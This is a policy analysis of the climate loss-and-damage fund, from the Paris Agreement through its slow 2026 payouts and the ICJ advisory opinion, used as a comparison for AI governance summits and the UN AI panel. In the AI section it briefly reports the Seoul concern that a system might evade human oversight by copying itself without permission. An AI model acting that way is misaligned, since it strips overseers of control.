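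Other governments had reason to take the warning seriously because they had watched the United States reject the Kyoto Protocol. A hostile Congress gave the American negotiators bargaining power by making a refusal easy to believe. The most vulnerable states could also credibly refuse. Small island states in particular had made clear that they would not accept an agreement without loss and damage.

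The leaders of the United States, Jamaica, Saint Lucia and Tuvalu worked out the compromise in private. The other parties saw it in the last hours of the conference, when there was little time left to change it. The compromise had two parts, which the parties put in separate documents.

In Article 8 of the Paris Agreement, the parties recognised the importance of "averting, minimizing and addressing loss and damage". Adaptation is covered separately in Article 7, so claimants had obtained the distinction between the two that they had lost at Doha. Article 8 also secured the future of the Warsaw Mechanism and listed subjects for cooperation, including irreversible and non-economic losses.

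The parties accepted Article 8 on the condition, set out in paragraph 51 of the accompanying COP decision (1/CP.21), that it "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". Calliari and colleagues note that such express exclusions are relatively rare in environmental agreements.

Claimants gave up less than the wording of paragraph 51 might suggest. The paragraph concerns only Article 8 and does not cancel whatever rights states have under general international law, under which a state may be responsible for harm it causes abroad. When they joined the agreement, several Pacific states, including the Cook Islands and the Marshall Islands, formally declared that they were not giving up any rights concerning state responsibility or compensation for climate change. Nauru added that paragraph 51 did not stop the parties from raising the issue again. These declarations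 cannot bind the United States or any other state, but they make it harder to argue that the islands agreed to waive their claims.

The omission of money mattered more in practice. Article 9 obliges developed countries to provide finance for mitigation and adaptation but does not mention loss and damage. In later talks, those countries argued that they therefore had no duty to pay for it. The wording of Article 8, which refers to "averting, minimizing and addressing" loss and damage, also caused trouble. Cutting emissions averts loss, adaptation minimises it, and only "addressing" concerns harm that has already happened. A donor could therefore count a solar farm as action on loss and damage. By 2022 American negotiators were using all three verbs whenever they could, while the G77 and China insisted on "addressing".

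The parties also argued about which body should oversee the Warsaw Mechanism. Developed countries preferred the meeting of the parties to the Paris Agreement, where paragraph 51 clearly applied. Developing countries wanted the COP to keep its authority, because the COP acts under the 1992 Convention and the exclusion in paragraph 51 concerned only an article of the Paris Agreement. The parties had still not settled the matter at Glasgow in 2021.

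### Advice and dialogue instead of a facility

After the Paris Agreement took effect, discussion of paying for loss and damage turned mainly to insurance, which developed countries favoured. Mali, speaking for the African Group in 2017, objected that market insurance did not suit countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Market insurance is also unsuited to slow losses in any country. An insurer can cover a town against cyclones because in most years none will hit it, but cannot profitably cover land that the sea is almost certain to take.

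At Madrid in 2019, developing states asked for additional money but got the Santiago Network, which puts vulnerable countries in touch with organisations that can give technical help, such as finding an engineer or a specialist in relocation. The parties created the network without deciding how it would work. Two years later, at Glasgow, they agreed on its functions, and donors pledged some funding.

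The G77 and China went to Glasgow with a larger request, a Glasgow Loss and Damage Facility that would provide finance. The United States, the European Union and Australia resisted, arguing that states first needed to understand better how such a fund would deliver money. The parties agreed instead to the Glasgow Dialogue, a series of discussions about funding that would run until 2024, with no obligation to create a fund. At its first session, in June 2022, wealthy countries including the United States argued that humanitarian aid and existing disaster programmes could address loss and damage if governments improved them.

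### How the fund passed at COP27

Developing states now wanted the question on the COP's formal agenda, and had repeatedly asked for this at preparatory meetings. The parties adopt the agenda by consensus, so opponents of a fund could have blocked the discussion. Talks over the item continued through the night before COP27 opened at Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, on 6 November 2022. The Egyptian presidency then announced that the parties had accepted the item, on the understanding that the outcome would not involve liability or compensation. Developing states had made the same concession in Paris, but this time they made it only to have the subject discussed.

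Pakistan chaired the G77 and China that year. Floods during the summer had killed more than 1,700 people there, affected about 33 million, and caused around $30 billion in damage and economic losses. The country speaking for the group therefore had a claim of its own, based on losses that had already occurred.

It also spoke for states with quite different interests. *The new climate fund for loss and damage of the Paris Agreement* reports that finance for loss and damage had long been a priority only for the island states. The common position at COP27 depended on the Arab Group and on Brazil, South Africa, India and China, which supported a fund on the basis that "common but differentiated responsibilities" would govern who paid and that every developing country could receive money. This meant that China would not have to pay and that large middle-income countries could apply. The islands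 gained powerful allies but accepted that more countries could compete with them for the money.

The European Union changed its position late. Climate Home News' *EU opens the door to a loss and damage facility* reported that Frans Timmermans, who led the EU delegation, first indicated that the EU could consider a facility if China contributed, but could not consider deciding on one that year. Agence Europe's *COP27, Frans Timmermans says focus should not just be on creation* reported that he was still looking for alternatives to a fund on 16 November. The Egyptian presidency circulated a draft with three options: a fund immediately, arrangements that would lead to a fund, and arrangements with no mention of one.

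At 11 p.m. on 17 November, Timmermans offered to create the fund at COP27. The talks had seemed deadlocked only hours earlier, according to Corporate Knights' *In eleventh hour COP27 pitch, EU proposes climate loss and damage fund*. He wanted stronger commitments on emissions in return and called the package "our final offer" (BNN Bloomberg, 2022). He also asked for a "broad donor base", which Chronicle.lu's *EU proposes middle path on climate damage fund to unblock COP27 talks* (2022) took to mean payments from China and other large emerging economies.

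The parties adopted the fund on 20 November. The EU obtained only some of its terms.

| What the EU asked for | What the parties agreed at COP27 |
|---|---|
| Money for the most vulnerable countries | The fund would help "particularly vulnerable" developing countries, but the parties did not say which countries those were |
| A wider group of donors | They named no donors and asked a committee to look for sources |
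| Other reforms alongside the fund, for example at development banks | They agreed to wider "funding arrangements", of which the fund was one part |
| Global emissions to peak by 2025 | They left this out |
| A phase-down of oil and gas as well as coal | They repeated the earlier language on coal only |

The EU had attempted issue linkage, which means negotiating two matters as one package so that a state accepts less on one in return for more on the other. But it offered the fund to one group of states and needed concessions from another. The islands already wanted faster emissions cuts. Oil exporters and some large emitters did not, and they had much less to lose if the fund failed. Once the EU had made its offer publicly, withdrawing it would have hurt mainly the islands, and the EU would have taken much of the blame.

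An AI bargain could have the same problem. If the United States and China offered money for redress in return for support on frontier safety rules, states without frontier developers could give their votes and approval, but they would have no frontier development to restrain.

### Why the claim succeeded

Weak states obtained something that stronger states had opposed for three decades. In *The Politics of (and Behind) the UNFCCC's Loss and Damage Mechanism*, Calliari, Surminski and Mysiak (2019) had already called earlier such gains a "structuralist paradox", because theories that explain negotiations by states' relative power would predict the opposite.

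*The new climate fund for loss and damage of the Paris Agreement* treats unity among developing states as a central explanation for the 2022 fund, along with pressure from campaigners and the decisions accumulated since 2007. A split would have helped the fund's opponents. If China had offered to pay, or India had asked for a different kind of fund, rich countries could have waited for the G77 to resolve its differences. Unity was probably necessary in 2022, but it had not been enough a year earlier at Glasgow, where the group was also united and got only a dialogue.

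Disasters help to explain the timing. CSSN describes how Typhoon Haiyan made it embarrassing for rich states to block a mechanism in 2013, and the Pakistan floods increased the pressure in 2022. But the mechanism created in 2013 came without money. A disaster seems to make it harder for rich states to refuse outright, without determining how much they concede. Pakistan also chaired the developing countries' group in 2022, so nobody can say how much the same floods would have mattered if another country had been speaking for the group.

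Vanhala and Hestbaek (2016), in *Framing Climate Change Loss and Damage in UNFCCC Negotiations*, describe how, from 2008, a vague idea of "loss and damage" gradually replaced two more precise ones, compensation for harm and insurance against risk. An island minister could take the term to mean a debt, and an American official could take it to mean disaster aid. Vanhala and Hestbaek argue that this ambiguity helps explain why countries agreed to the Warsaw Mechanism despite earlier American opposition. The vaguer term also attracted more campaigners and press attention. By 2022 developing states were asking for a fund for "responding" to loss and damage, and supporters increasingly spoke of solidarity.

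Fear of liability, which Müller thinks most likely held up progress for twenty years, seems to have been only part of the problem. Paragraph 51 dealt with liability at Paris in 2015, at least within the climate talks, but rich countries refused a fund for seven more years. They presumably disliked the cost as well as the legal risk. In the same chapter on the structuralist paradox, Calliari, Mysiak and their co-author recommend appealing to the donors' own interests, such as reliable supply chains and less migration. That might persuade donors to give money when a promise of no liability had not, though the benefits to any one donor would be hard to show.

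Scholars disagree most about the small institutional steps. *The new climate fund for loss and damage of the Paris Agreement* treats them as groundwork that gave the parties a minimal shared understanding of loss and damage. CSSN describes much of the same history as obstruction, in which the parties got repeated workshops instead of money. Both readings fit the evidence. The steps let opponents delay for years at little expense, but each one also removed a reason for delay. When rich states said at Glasgow that they needed to understand the subject better, the parties had already been running work programmes on it for a decade.

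Glasgow and COP27 are the most useful comparison because they were only a year apart. At both, the G77 and China were united, the language had already softened, and the same institutions existed. The new factors at COP27 were the floods, Pakistan's chairmanship, the agenda item and the EU's change of position. These are the most likely reasons the fund came in 2022, though we cannot tell from one case how much each contributed.

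The softer language better explains what kind of fund it was. Resilience (2025) states that the fund "can only really exist as a charitable act". That may be too strong, since the parties never seriously tested a binding fund without liability. Still, the states expected to pay accepted the idea only after claimants had dropped both the legal basis and the formula. Norland, which would have been billed $1.2 billion under the 1991 proposal, could decide under the 2022 decision how much to contribute, if anything.

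## What the Fund pays, and the legal route to compensation

When COP27 created the Fund for responding to Loss and Damage in 2022, it left the rules to a committee of 14 developing-country and 10 developed-country members. The parties adopted the committee's text on the first day of COP28 in Dubai, in November 2023, and governments began pledging money the same day. Three years after its creation, the Fund had still paid nothing to any country. Meanwhile, the International Court of Justice opened a second route by finding that states injured by climate change may be entitled to compensation under general international law.

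### The rules agreed in Dubai

Developed countries wanted the Fund to fill a few gaps that other institutions neglect, such as relocation and non-economic losses, in a limited group of very vulnerable countries. Developing countries wanted it to serve all of them and to cover everything from rebuilding after a cyclone to slow sea-level rise, and they largely got this wider scope. The governing instrument allows the Fund to pay for reconstruction, relocation, displacement and better climate data, though with a "focus on priority gaps". Developing countries that are "particularly vulnerable" can apply, but the parties again did not list which countries those are.

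Developing countries lost the dispute over money. They wanted the Fund to be able to commit at least $100 billion a year, but developed countries replied that the committee had no mandate to discuss the Fund's size. The parties set no target and described contributions as voluntary. Climate Funds Update (2026), a briefing on the Fund's first two years, contrasts this wording with the Green Climate Fund's 2011 rules, which say that fund "will receive financial inputs from developed country Parties". The parties also repeated the exclusion of liability and compensation from paragraph 51 of the Paris decision.

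A board of 26 members runs the Fund. Developing countries hold 14 seats, including two for small island states and two for the least developed countries, and developed countries hold 12. If the board cannot reach consensus, a decision needs the support of four-fifths of the members voting, or 21 votes if all 26 vote. In that case, developing countries need at least seven votes from developed countries to approve a project, despite having a majority. The United States gave up its seat in March 2025, and Australia took it.

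The committee argued at length over whether the World Bank should host the Fund. Developed countries said that the Fund would start faster and attract more money if the Bank held its money and housed its staff. Developing countries feared that the Bank's involvement would make the Fund less accountable to the parties. They accepted the Bank as host for four years, on 11 conditions. For example, the Bank must let the Fund apply its own eligibility rules and must let it pay states that are not members of the Bank, such as Cuba. COP33 can make the arrangement permanent in 2028 if an independent assessment finds that the Bank has met the conditions.

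The hardest condition to meet has been direct access, which means a government or national institution receives money without going through a development bank or a UN agency. Many developing countries particularly want direct budget support. If Solomon Islands received a grant this way, the money would go into the government's budget, and its ministries would rebuild the houses or move the village. Without direct access, an intermediary such as the UN Development Programme would run the project for a fee.

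Before the Fund can pay a government directly, outside experts must find that the government's financial controls and social safeguards are "functionally equivalent" to those of a development bank. The Fund's own staff cannot do this, because they are technically World Bank employees and the hosting agreement bars them from appraising requests. The experts use assessments that the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund or a similar body has already made. A government without one needs a new assessment, which will probably mean a long wait. Climate Funds Update expects many applicants to choose a familiar intermediary to save time, in which case the first projects will not test direct budget support.

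The problem had not eased by July 2026. *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction over World Bank Role* (Hong, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Bank did not accept the board's method of judging equivalence. The dispute also delayed much smaller sums. According to SLYCAN Trust's *Key Outcomes of the 8th meeting of the Board of the Fund*, the board had set aside $7.5 million a year to help governments prepare applications, capped at $250,000 per country. In July, members could not agree whether the Bank or the board's co-chairs should sign the agreements for this money. If the Bank signed, the board would first have to declare every recipient functionally equivalent, even though the money was partly meant to help countries reach that standard.

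ActionAid USA's *Starved for Resources* (2026) recalls the promise that using the Bank would be easier and faster, and blames the Bank's arrangements for much of the delay. The criticism is fair on direct access but less convincing on the overall pace, since the Green Climate Fund, which the parties created as an independent institution in 2010, also took until 2015 to approve its first projects. The Bank's hosting charges, about $1 million in 2025, are a smaller concern than the restrictions on who can receive money.

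In April 2025 the board created a start-up phase called the Barbados Implementation Modalities. Bomzan (2025), in *Loss and Damage Fund Board establishes modalities for start-up phase*, reports that the phase was to spend $250 million in 2025 and 2026. Each request can be for a grant of between $5 million and $20 million, for one country or several. At least half the money must go to small island states and the least developed countries. Many other developing-country members accepted this floor only on the understanding that it would not bind later rounds. The maximum grant is very little for a country rebuilding after a national disaster. The minimum is 200 times the cost of reinforcing the sea wall at Walande, so a village of that size could benefit only through a larger programme.

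### Pledged, paid in and paid out

Press reports and campaigners use several different sums to describe the Fund's size, and most of them are correct for something.

| Sum | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged by governments | $822 million | October 2026 |
| Pledged, with no signed agreement | $197 million | July 2026 |
| Signed but not yet paid | $128 million | July 2026 |
| Paid in and available | $474 million | July 2026 |
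| Allocated to start-up projects | $342 million | July 2026 |
| Requested by countries | about $2.8 billion | July 2026 |
| Set aside for Nepal | $20 million | October 2026 |
| Paid to any country | nothing | November 2026 |

Governments pledged about $661 million at COP28, but only $112 million in 2024 and $32 million in 2025. The largest pledges came from Italy, France, Germany and the United Arab Emirates, at roughly $100 million each. The Emirates count as a developing country under the Convention, so the European Union did get a slightly broader group of donors than usual. The United States pledged $17.5 million under President Biden and paid it.

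Donors have also been slow to turn pledges into cash. In February 2026 Italy had not signed an agreement for any of its pledge, and France had signed for only about half. Together they accounted for four-fifths of the unsigned money. *Loss & Damage Fund* (Palmuu, 2026) cites the World Bank's July report for the Fund's balance of $474 million, which includes $27 million in promissory notes that the Fund has not yet cashed. The Bank treats these notes as cash, but Richard Sherman, South Africa's board member, was less comfortable with them and alluded to Britain's decision earlier in the year to halve a pledge to the Green Climate Fund.

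The first call for projects drew far more requests than the board could fund. The Fund received 176 requests from 119 countries, worth about $2.8 billion, according to its own account of its July meeting (FRLD 2026). Pakistan submitted three, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2026). It requested $20 million for recovery after climate disasters, $18 million for health services that can withstand them, and $20 million to compensate the owners of private fish farms and repair public hatcheries that flash floods had damaged. The health request could equally have gone to an adaptation fund, while the fish-farm request looks very much like compensation, whatever term the governing decision uses.

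In July the board raised the start-up allocation from $250 million to $342 million. That would meet 12% of the amount requested, up from 9%, and pay for about 21 of the 176 projects at the average request of $15.9 million. Even if governments paid everything they have pledged and the Fund had no running costs, it could meet only 29% of the amount requested. The least developed countries made 62 of the requests, and at the average size those alone would cost nearly $1 billion. The requests are an imperfect guide to need, because applicants had reason to ask for as much as they could, but the $20 million cap prevented them from asking for anything close to the cost of a major disaster.

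AFP's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026) gives a much lower figure, reporting that the board promised to award "a total of $92 million" in December. In the decision that Hong quotes, the board added this amount to the allocation as "additional resources" for an "initial starter package" of projects, plus $8 million for fees. AFP's figure is therefore reasonable for the December package but not for the whole start-up phase, which still has $342 million. At the average size, $92 million would pay for about six projects. Ali Tauqeer Sheikh, Pakistan's board member, told Dawn that he expected around a dozen approvals, which would cost roughly $190 million, so the board would also have to use some of the original $250 million.

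As of early December 2026, the Fund's board has yet to approve a project. It could have approved its first projects in July, when staff had finished processing four requests, from Jamaica, Ivory Coast, Nigeria and Haiti, together worth $77.4 million. But almost 100 requests had arrived on the deadline of 15 June, and members did not want to commit nearly a third of the original allocation before seeing more of the others. According to Hong, developed-country members wanted to wait until 2027. Developing countries resisted, and the board compromised by moving its next meeting from October to December. It is due to consider the starter package in Manila from 15 to 18 December.

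Little money remains for anything else. Palmuu reports that the July decisions would leave the Fund with "less than a million" dollars to commit, but by the figures in the same article, $96.5 million would remain. The Nepal decision has since reduced that to about $75 million, not counting any new payments. The co-chairs have warned that the Fund could run out of capital by the end of 2027, but developed countries rejected a proposal for a pledging event in 2026.

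### Nepal and the argument over speed

In late August 2026 an avalanche of ice and rock caused floods in Nepal that killed more than 1,400 people and left over 5,000 missing. The Fund's application window had closed two months earlier. Nepal wrote to the board anyway, and at an extraordinary online meeting on 22 October the board agreed to set aside $20 million, its first commitment to any country. CNA's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million in aid* reports that Nepal's government put the cost of reconstruction at $4.78 billion. The Fund's contribution would cover 0.4% of that. The United States, which no longer sits on the board, had already announced $31 million in flood recovery support.

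Nepal does not have the money yet. It must submit a proposal, the board must approve it, and there is no firm timetable. UA.News' *UN fund earmarks $20 million for Nepal after floods* notes that the board also set aside $1.6 million for administration. Even so, the board committed the money for Nepal two months after the disaster, which was fast by its standards. Jamaica, where a hurricane caused enormous destruction in October 2025, was one of the four countries with a request ready in July 2026 and is still waiting. After that hurricane, the board's French co-chair said the Fund was not meant to provide a humanitarian response.

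Every member supported the decision on Nepal, but they disagreed about what it meant. Germany's representative said it should not set a precedent, and Japan's called it exceptional. Jan Dusík, speaking for the European Union, said it was no precedent but offered lessons for the Fund's long-term design. Sheikh replied, "Please do not define the boundaries for learning." Georg Børsting of Norway, a co-chair, later told AFP that the board had shown only that it could hold this kind of meeting.

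Contributors have a practical reason to resist a precedent. If every country with a disaster of this size could claim $20 million outside the normal process, four more disasters would use up the uncommitted money. Countries that had applied on time would also have grounds to complain. Vulnerable countries answer that fixed application windows suit disasters badly, because disasters happen at any time of year. A standing rule would also be fairer than an extraordinary meeting, since a less prominent disaster might not create enough pressure for one.

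They took this argument to COP31 in November. An early draft asked the board to prioritise procedures for rapid payment and to consider triggers, which are measurable conditions, such as a certain amount of rainfall, that release money automatically. China wanted a deadline so that the next disaster would not need another special meeting. The EU called such instructions "micro-managing", and the negotiators chairing the talks removed the reference. The parties only encouraged the board to draw on its experience, including the Nepal meeting, when it designs the Fund's long-term model. Hong (2026), in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*, also quotes a passage in which the parties describe the money set aside in October as "piloting" an approach to requests outside the normal window. That wording is some help to countries that want to use the approach again.

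The argument over who should pay centred on one sentence of the Dubai decision, in which the parties urge developed countries "to continue to provide support" and encourage others to do so "on a voluntary basis". The Arab Group reads "voluntary" as applying only to the others, so developed countries still have a duty to provide support. Developed countries say that all contributions to the Fund are voluntary, and at COP31 the EU and Canada opposed even a reference to the sentence. The least developed countries wanted the parties to call on developed countries for new and substantial grants. A weaker draft recognised the importance of adequate and predictable resources. The parties failed to agree on the summit's overall political text but did adopt a decision on the Fund, which included neither the call for grants nor the weaker wording.

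### The advisory opinion on responsibility

Vanuatu, which had proposed the insurance pool in 1991, led the campaign to take the question of responsibility to court. In 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do to protect the climate and what legal consequences they face if they cause it significant harm. The judges answered unanimously in July 2025 in an advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*. The opinion is not binding, but it carries great weight as an interpretation of binding rules.

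The court held that the ordinary rules on state responsibility apply to breaches of the climate treaties and to loss and damage. It rejected the argument, made by several large emitters, that the treaties formed a complete system that left no room for claims under general law. The holding supports the Pacific states that had reserved their right to claim when they joined the Paris Agreement.

Under the opinion, a state is in breach if it fails to use due diligence, which means taking the measures reasonably expected of a state with its means and knowledge. Emitting greenhouse gases is not unlawful in itself, but the court said that a breach could involve producing or consuming fossil fuels, licensing exploration for them, or subsidising them. States must also regulate private companies. These duties come from customary international law as well as from treaties, so they still apply to the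 United States, which left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

A state cannot escape responsibility by arguing that many others contributed to the problem. An injured state may bring a claim against any one of the states in breach, and the court noted that scientists can calculate each state's share of historical and current emissions.

A state can prove a breach without proving damage, but to get compensation it must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its loss. The court split this into two questions. The first is whether human-caused climate change led to a particular event or trend, which science can help to answer. The second is how far the damage can be traced to a particular state or group of states, which judges would have to decide on the evidence in each case. The court accepted that the causal link is more tenuous than with local pollution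 but did not think it impossible to prove.

A successful claimant could ask the responsible state to restore what it damaged, for example by rebuilding infrastructure, or to pay compensation where restoration is impossible. It could also ask for an apology. Where the evidence does not allow an exact calculation, judges may in exceptional cases award a single overall sum. The court did this in 2022 when it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for damage caused during a war. The Congo had claimed more than $11 billion.

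The court said much less about how differentiation between states would affect the compensation they owe. It gave no test for when a country stops being "developing", so a claimant cannot be sure whether a court would hold China or a rich Gulf state to the standard expected of Germany. Differentiation also seems to affect what each state must do rather than how much it must pay after a breach. A richer state has to do more to show due diligence, but the usual rule is full reparation for the harm a breach causes, and the court did not say whether a poorer state would owe less.

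Being badly exposed to climate change does not give a state a stronger legal claim either. The court said that particularly vulnerable states are in principle entitled to the same remedies as other injured states. It did not fix a date from which states should have known enough about the danger to act, although that date affects how much of the developed countries' share of historical emissions could count against them.

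A claimant also needs a court that can hear the case. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China has none. Even a simple environmental case can be slow and yield little. Costa Rica's 2010 suit against Nicaragua involved one defendant and damage to a small, well-defined area of wetland. Costa Rica claimed about $6.7 million, and in 2018 the court awarded it less than $380,000.

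### From emissions to a share of the cost

Attribution science deals mainly with the court's first question. Researchers define an event, such as the heaviest five days of rain in a province, and use weather records and climate models to estimate how often it happens in today's climate. They then do the same for a climate without human-caused warming and compare the two estimates. World Weather Attribution, an international research group, used this method to study the 2022 floods in Pakistan. It estimated that the heaviest five-day rainfall in the provinces of Sindh and Balochistan was about 75% more intense than it would have been without warming, but warned that the uncertainty was large.

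An invented flood shows how one gets from there to a sum of money. Suppose it would have had a 1% chance of happening each year without warming and now has a 4% chance. The fraction of the present risk that is due to warming is:

attributable fraction = 1 − (chance without warming ÷ chance with warming) = 1 − (1 ÷ 4) = 75%

If the flood did $1 billion of damage, this method attributes $750 million of it to climate change. A state that caused 10% of the warming would account for $75 million. But the court treats the state's failure of diligence as the wrong, rather than its emissions, so if diligent policies would have avoided a third of its contribution, it would owe $25 million.

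Researchers can also estimate how much smaller the flood would have been without warming, rather than how much likelier warming made it. Suppose the river would still have burst its banks and done $600 million of damage. Climate change then accounts for the other $400 million, and the state's bill falls to about $13 million. The two methods answer different questions, so neither is simply wrong, and no international court has yet had to choose between them.

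The state's 10% also depends on choices that scientists cannot make for the court. Britain's share is larger if the count begins in 1850 than if it begins in 1990. Emissions from making exported goods could count against the country that produces the goods or the country that buys them. The last step is the hardest because there is no agreed way to calculate how much a state would have emitted if it had acted with due diligence.

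Some researchers estimate losses from warming in general instead of from a single disaster. *National attribution of historical climate damages* (Callahan and Mankin, 2022) estimates that emissions from the United States and from China each cost the world more than $1.8 trillion in lost income between 1990 and 2014. The paper combines a simple climate model, run with and without each country's emissions, with statistics on how temperature affects economic growth. Economists disagree about how long temperature's effect on growth lasts, so a defendant would certainly contest the amount.

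A defendant could also point to causes closer to the damage, such as houses on a flood plain or a missing warning system. The island states foresaw this objection in their 1991 proposal. Nepal's disaster would be harder to attribute than heavy rain, because there are fewer comparable avalanches on record and local geology may matter as much as temperature.

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German power company RWE for 0.47% of the cost of protecting his town from a glacial lake, matching RWE's estimated share of industrial greenhouse gas emissions. In May 2025 a court in Hamm, Germany, dismissed his claim because it put the risk of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at only about 1%. But the court accepted that, in principle, German law could require a large emitter to contribute to such costs in proportion to its emissions.

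### A fund that can grow or a way to avoid a duty

Supporters of the Fund can point out that developing countries now have an institution they lacked before 2022. It sits under both climate treaties and has its own staff and a board on which developing countries hold the majority. Governments must consider replenishing it every four years, and the 119 countries that applied for money have a direct interest in its growth. The board also relaxed its procedures for Nepal within two months when enough members insisted.

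Critics reply that contributors gained a lot by pledging $822 million. They can cite the Fund when asked what they are doing about loss and damage, but they have not accepted any duty to pay or any minimum amount. Climate Funds Update warns that the Fund could remain "a largely empty shell". Published estimates of developing countries' losses are very uncertain, but they start at around $400 billion a year, and all the pledges so far amount to about 0.2% of that figure.

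The criticism has more political than legal force. Contributors had never accepted a duty to pay for loss and damage, so the Fund did not release them from one, and the advisory opinion confirms that claims under general law survive. Vanuatu did not give up on the courts because of the Fund, and pursued the opinion while the Fund's board was being set up. Contributors did avoid a new and more easily enforced obligation in Dubai, such as a payment formula or a minimum payment, but there is little sign that they would have agreed to one.

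Other climate funds give a mixed picture of how much this one might grow. The Green Climate Fund began with about $10 billion in pledges and has attracted similar amounts since, whereas the Adaptation Fund started small and still misses modest targets. The new Fund is closer to the Adaptation Fund in its size and its dependence on yearly donations. Its first replenishment is due to start in 2027, according to UNFCCC (2025) documents from COP30. Governments would have to pledge roughly another $2 billion just to meet the requests the Fund has already received.

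## Which AI harms the international agenda covers

The first AI summit, in 2023, was mainly about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and other harms got less attention. By 2026, the largest meetings were mostly about access to AI and economic development. Catastrophe had become a subject for legislators in a few rich jurisdictions, and for talks among the countries and companies that build the most capable systems. The comparison with the climate regime therefore fits the 2023 summit better than the 2026 meetings, because it assumes that AI talks focus on catastrophe as the 1992 Convention focused on mitigation.

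### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain called the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to discuss frontier AI in particular. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through misuse or loss of control, and expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It also calls bias, privacy and deceptive content "critically important" issues, but the countries planned only to study frontier risks together and write national policies to deal with them. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries at the summit.

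Six months later, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, were more specific about catastrophe. They said a system could be severely dangerous if it could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by copying itself without permission. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit for thresholds above which the risk would be severe without safeguards. Sixteen companies separately promised to set such thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. National leaders only "note" the companies' promise in their own declaration.

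The Seoul ministers gave innovation and inclusivity as much attention as safety. They also encouraged everyone who builds or uses AI to "assess, prevent, mitigate and remedy adverse impacts". The word "remedy" is the closest the summits have come to redress, but the sentence commits no government to anything and leaves open who would pay.

The Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit. The organisers dropped "safety" from the title at Seoul, and France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit. The final Paris statement concentrated on digital divides, help for developing countries, the future of work and AI's energy use. Transformer's *Leaked* reported that an earlier draft "barely mentions AI risks". The final text recalled the voluntary commitments of the previous summits but did not contain the thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul. According to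 Business Standard, 58 countries signed, along with the EU and the African Union, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government wanted more on national security and on how global governance would work in practice. The US vice-president, JD Vance, attacked excessive regulation and told the summit he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), held in New Delhi that February, goes further in the same direction. Its seven pillars are skills, social access, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "harm". The governments noted only that a better understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. One heading mentions "resilience", but the text below it covers energy-efficient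 AI and its infrastructure, not a society's ability to withstand misuse or failure.

This milder text attracted far more support than the earlier ones, and both the United States and China backed it. The published list has 87 countries, the EU and one UN agency, although Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) counted 89 countries and the EU. AI companies also made voluntary commitments at the summit to share anonymous data on how people use AI, as evidence about jobs and skills, and to test their models in more languages. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

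Developing states got more of what they wanted into the declarations as more of them attended the summits, but this doesn't show that they pushed safety out. The host country sets much of a summit's agenda, and India wanted to talk about development. The United States, which has the most frontier developers, also changed its position after the 2024 election, and by 2025 it no longer wanted a declaration about safety. The Paris and New Delhi declarations might therefore have contained little about safety even with Bletchley's smaller guest list.

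### The United Nations track

The UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. It is a political agreement with no legal force, and AI governance is the last of its five objectives. The first two are closing digital divides and spreading the benefits of the digital economy. In the compact, governments promised to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue, and asked the secretary-general for ideas on voluntary funding to build AI capacity in developing countries. They limited the panel and the dialogue to non-military AI in a 2025 resolution.

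The first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers the widest range of harms of any official text. The panel's 40 members, who come from every region, warned that risk management is falling behind AI's capabilities and that this "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair, said in a statement from the United Nations (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The report also documents fraud, sexual abuse material made with AI, and deaths linked to chatbots that reinforced users' beliefs. It adds that countries in the global South are especially exposed to misuse because they have less capacity to cope.

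The panel can describe these dangers but cannot recommend policies. That restriction helps keep it out of political disputes, but it also means no government has to respond to its findings. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries. Participation was much broader than before. The panel cites an earlier UN count of 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that had taken no part in the major discussions on governing AI.

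One of the four thematic sessions was about safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but safety is not among the four areas of agreement that the co-chairs identified. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the outline by the UN's technology office (ODET), lists those areas as AI's promise for development (if governments weigh it against the risks), the divides in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation.

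More than 1,500 written submissions came in before the meeting. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. These priorities overlap more than they appear to in the ranking. Capacity can mean data centres and software engineers, but the panel also uses the word for the ability to test and regulate AI systems. For example, training officials to examine a model before a hospital uses it both builds capacity and improves safety.

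The UN process may be short-lived. Tanner and colleagues note that the General Assembly gave the panel three years but has authorised only one more dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### Which instruments carry duties

The summit declarations and the Global Digital Compact are not binding. The binding rules on frontier AI come from national and regional legislators.

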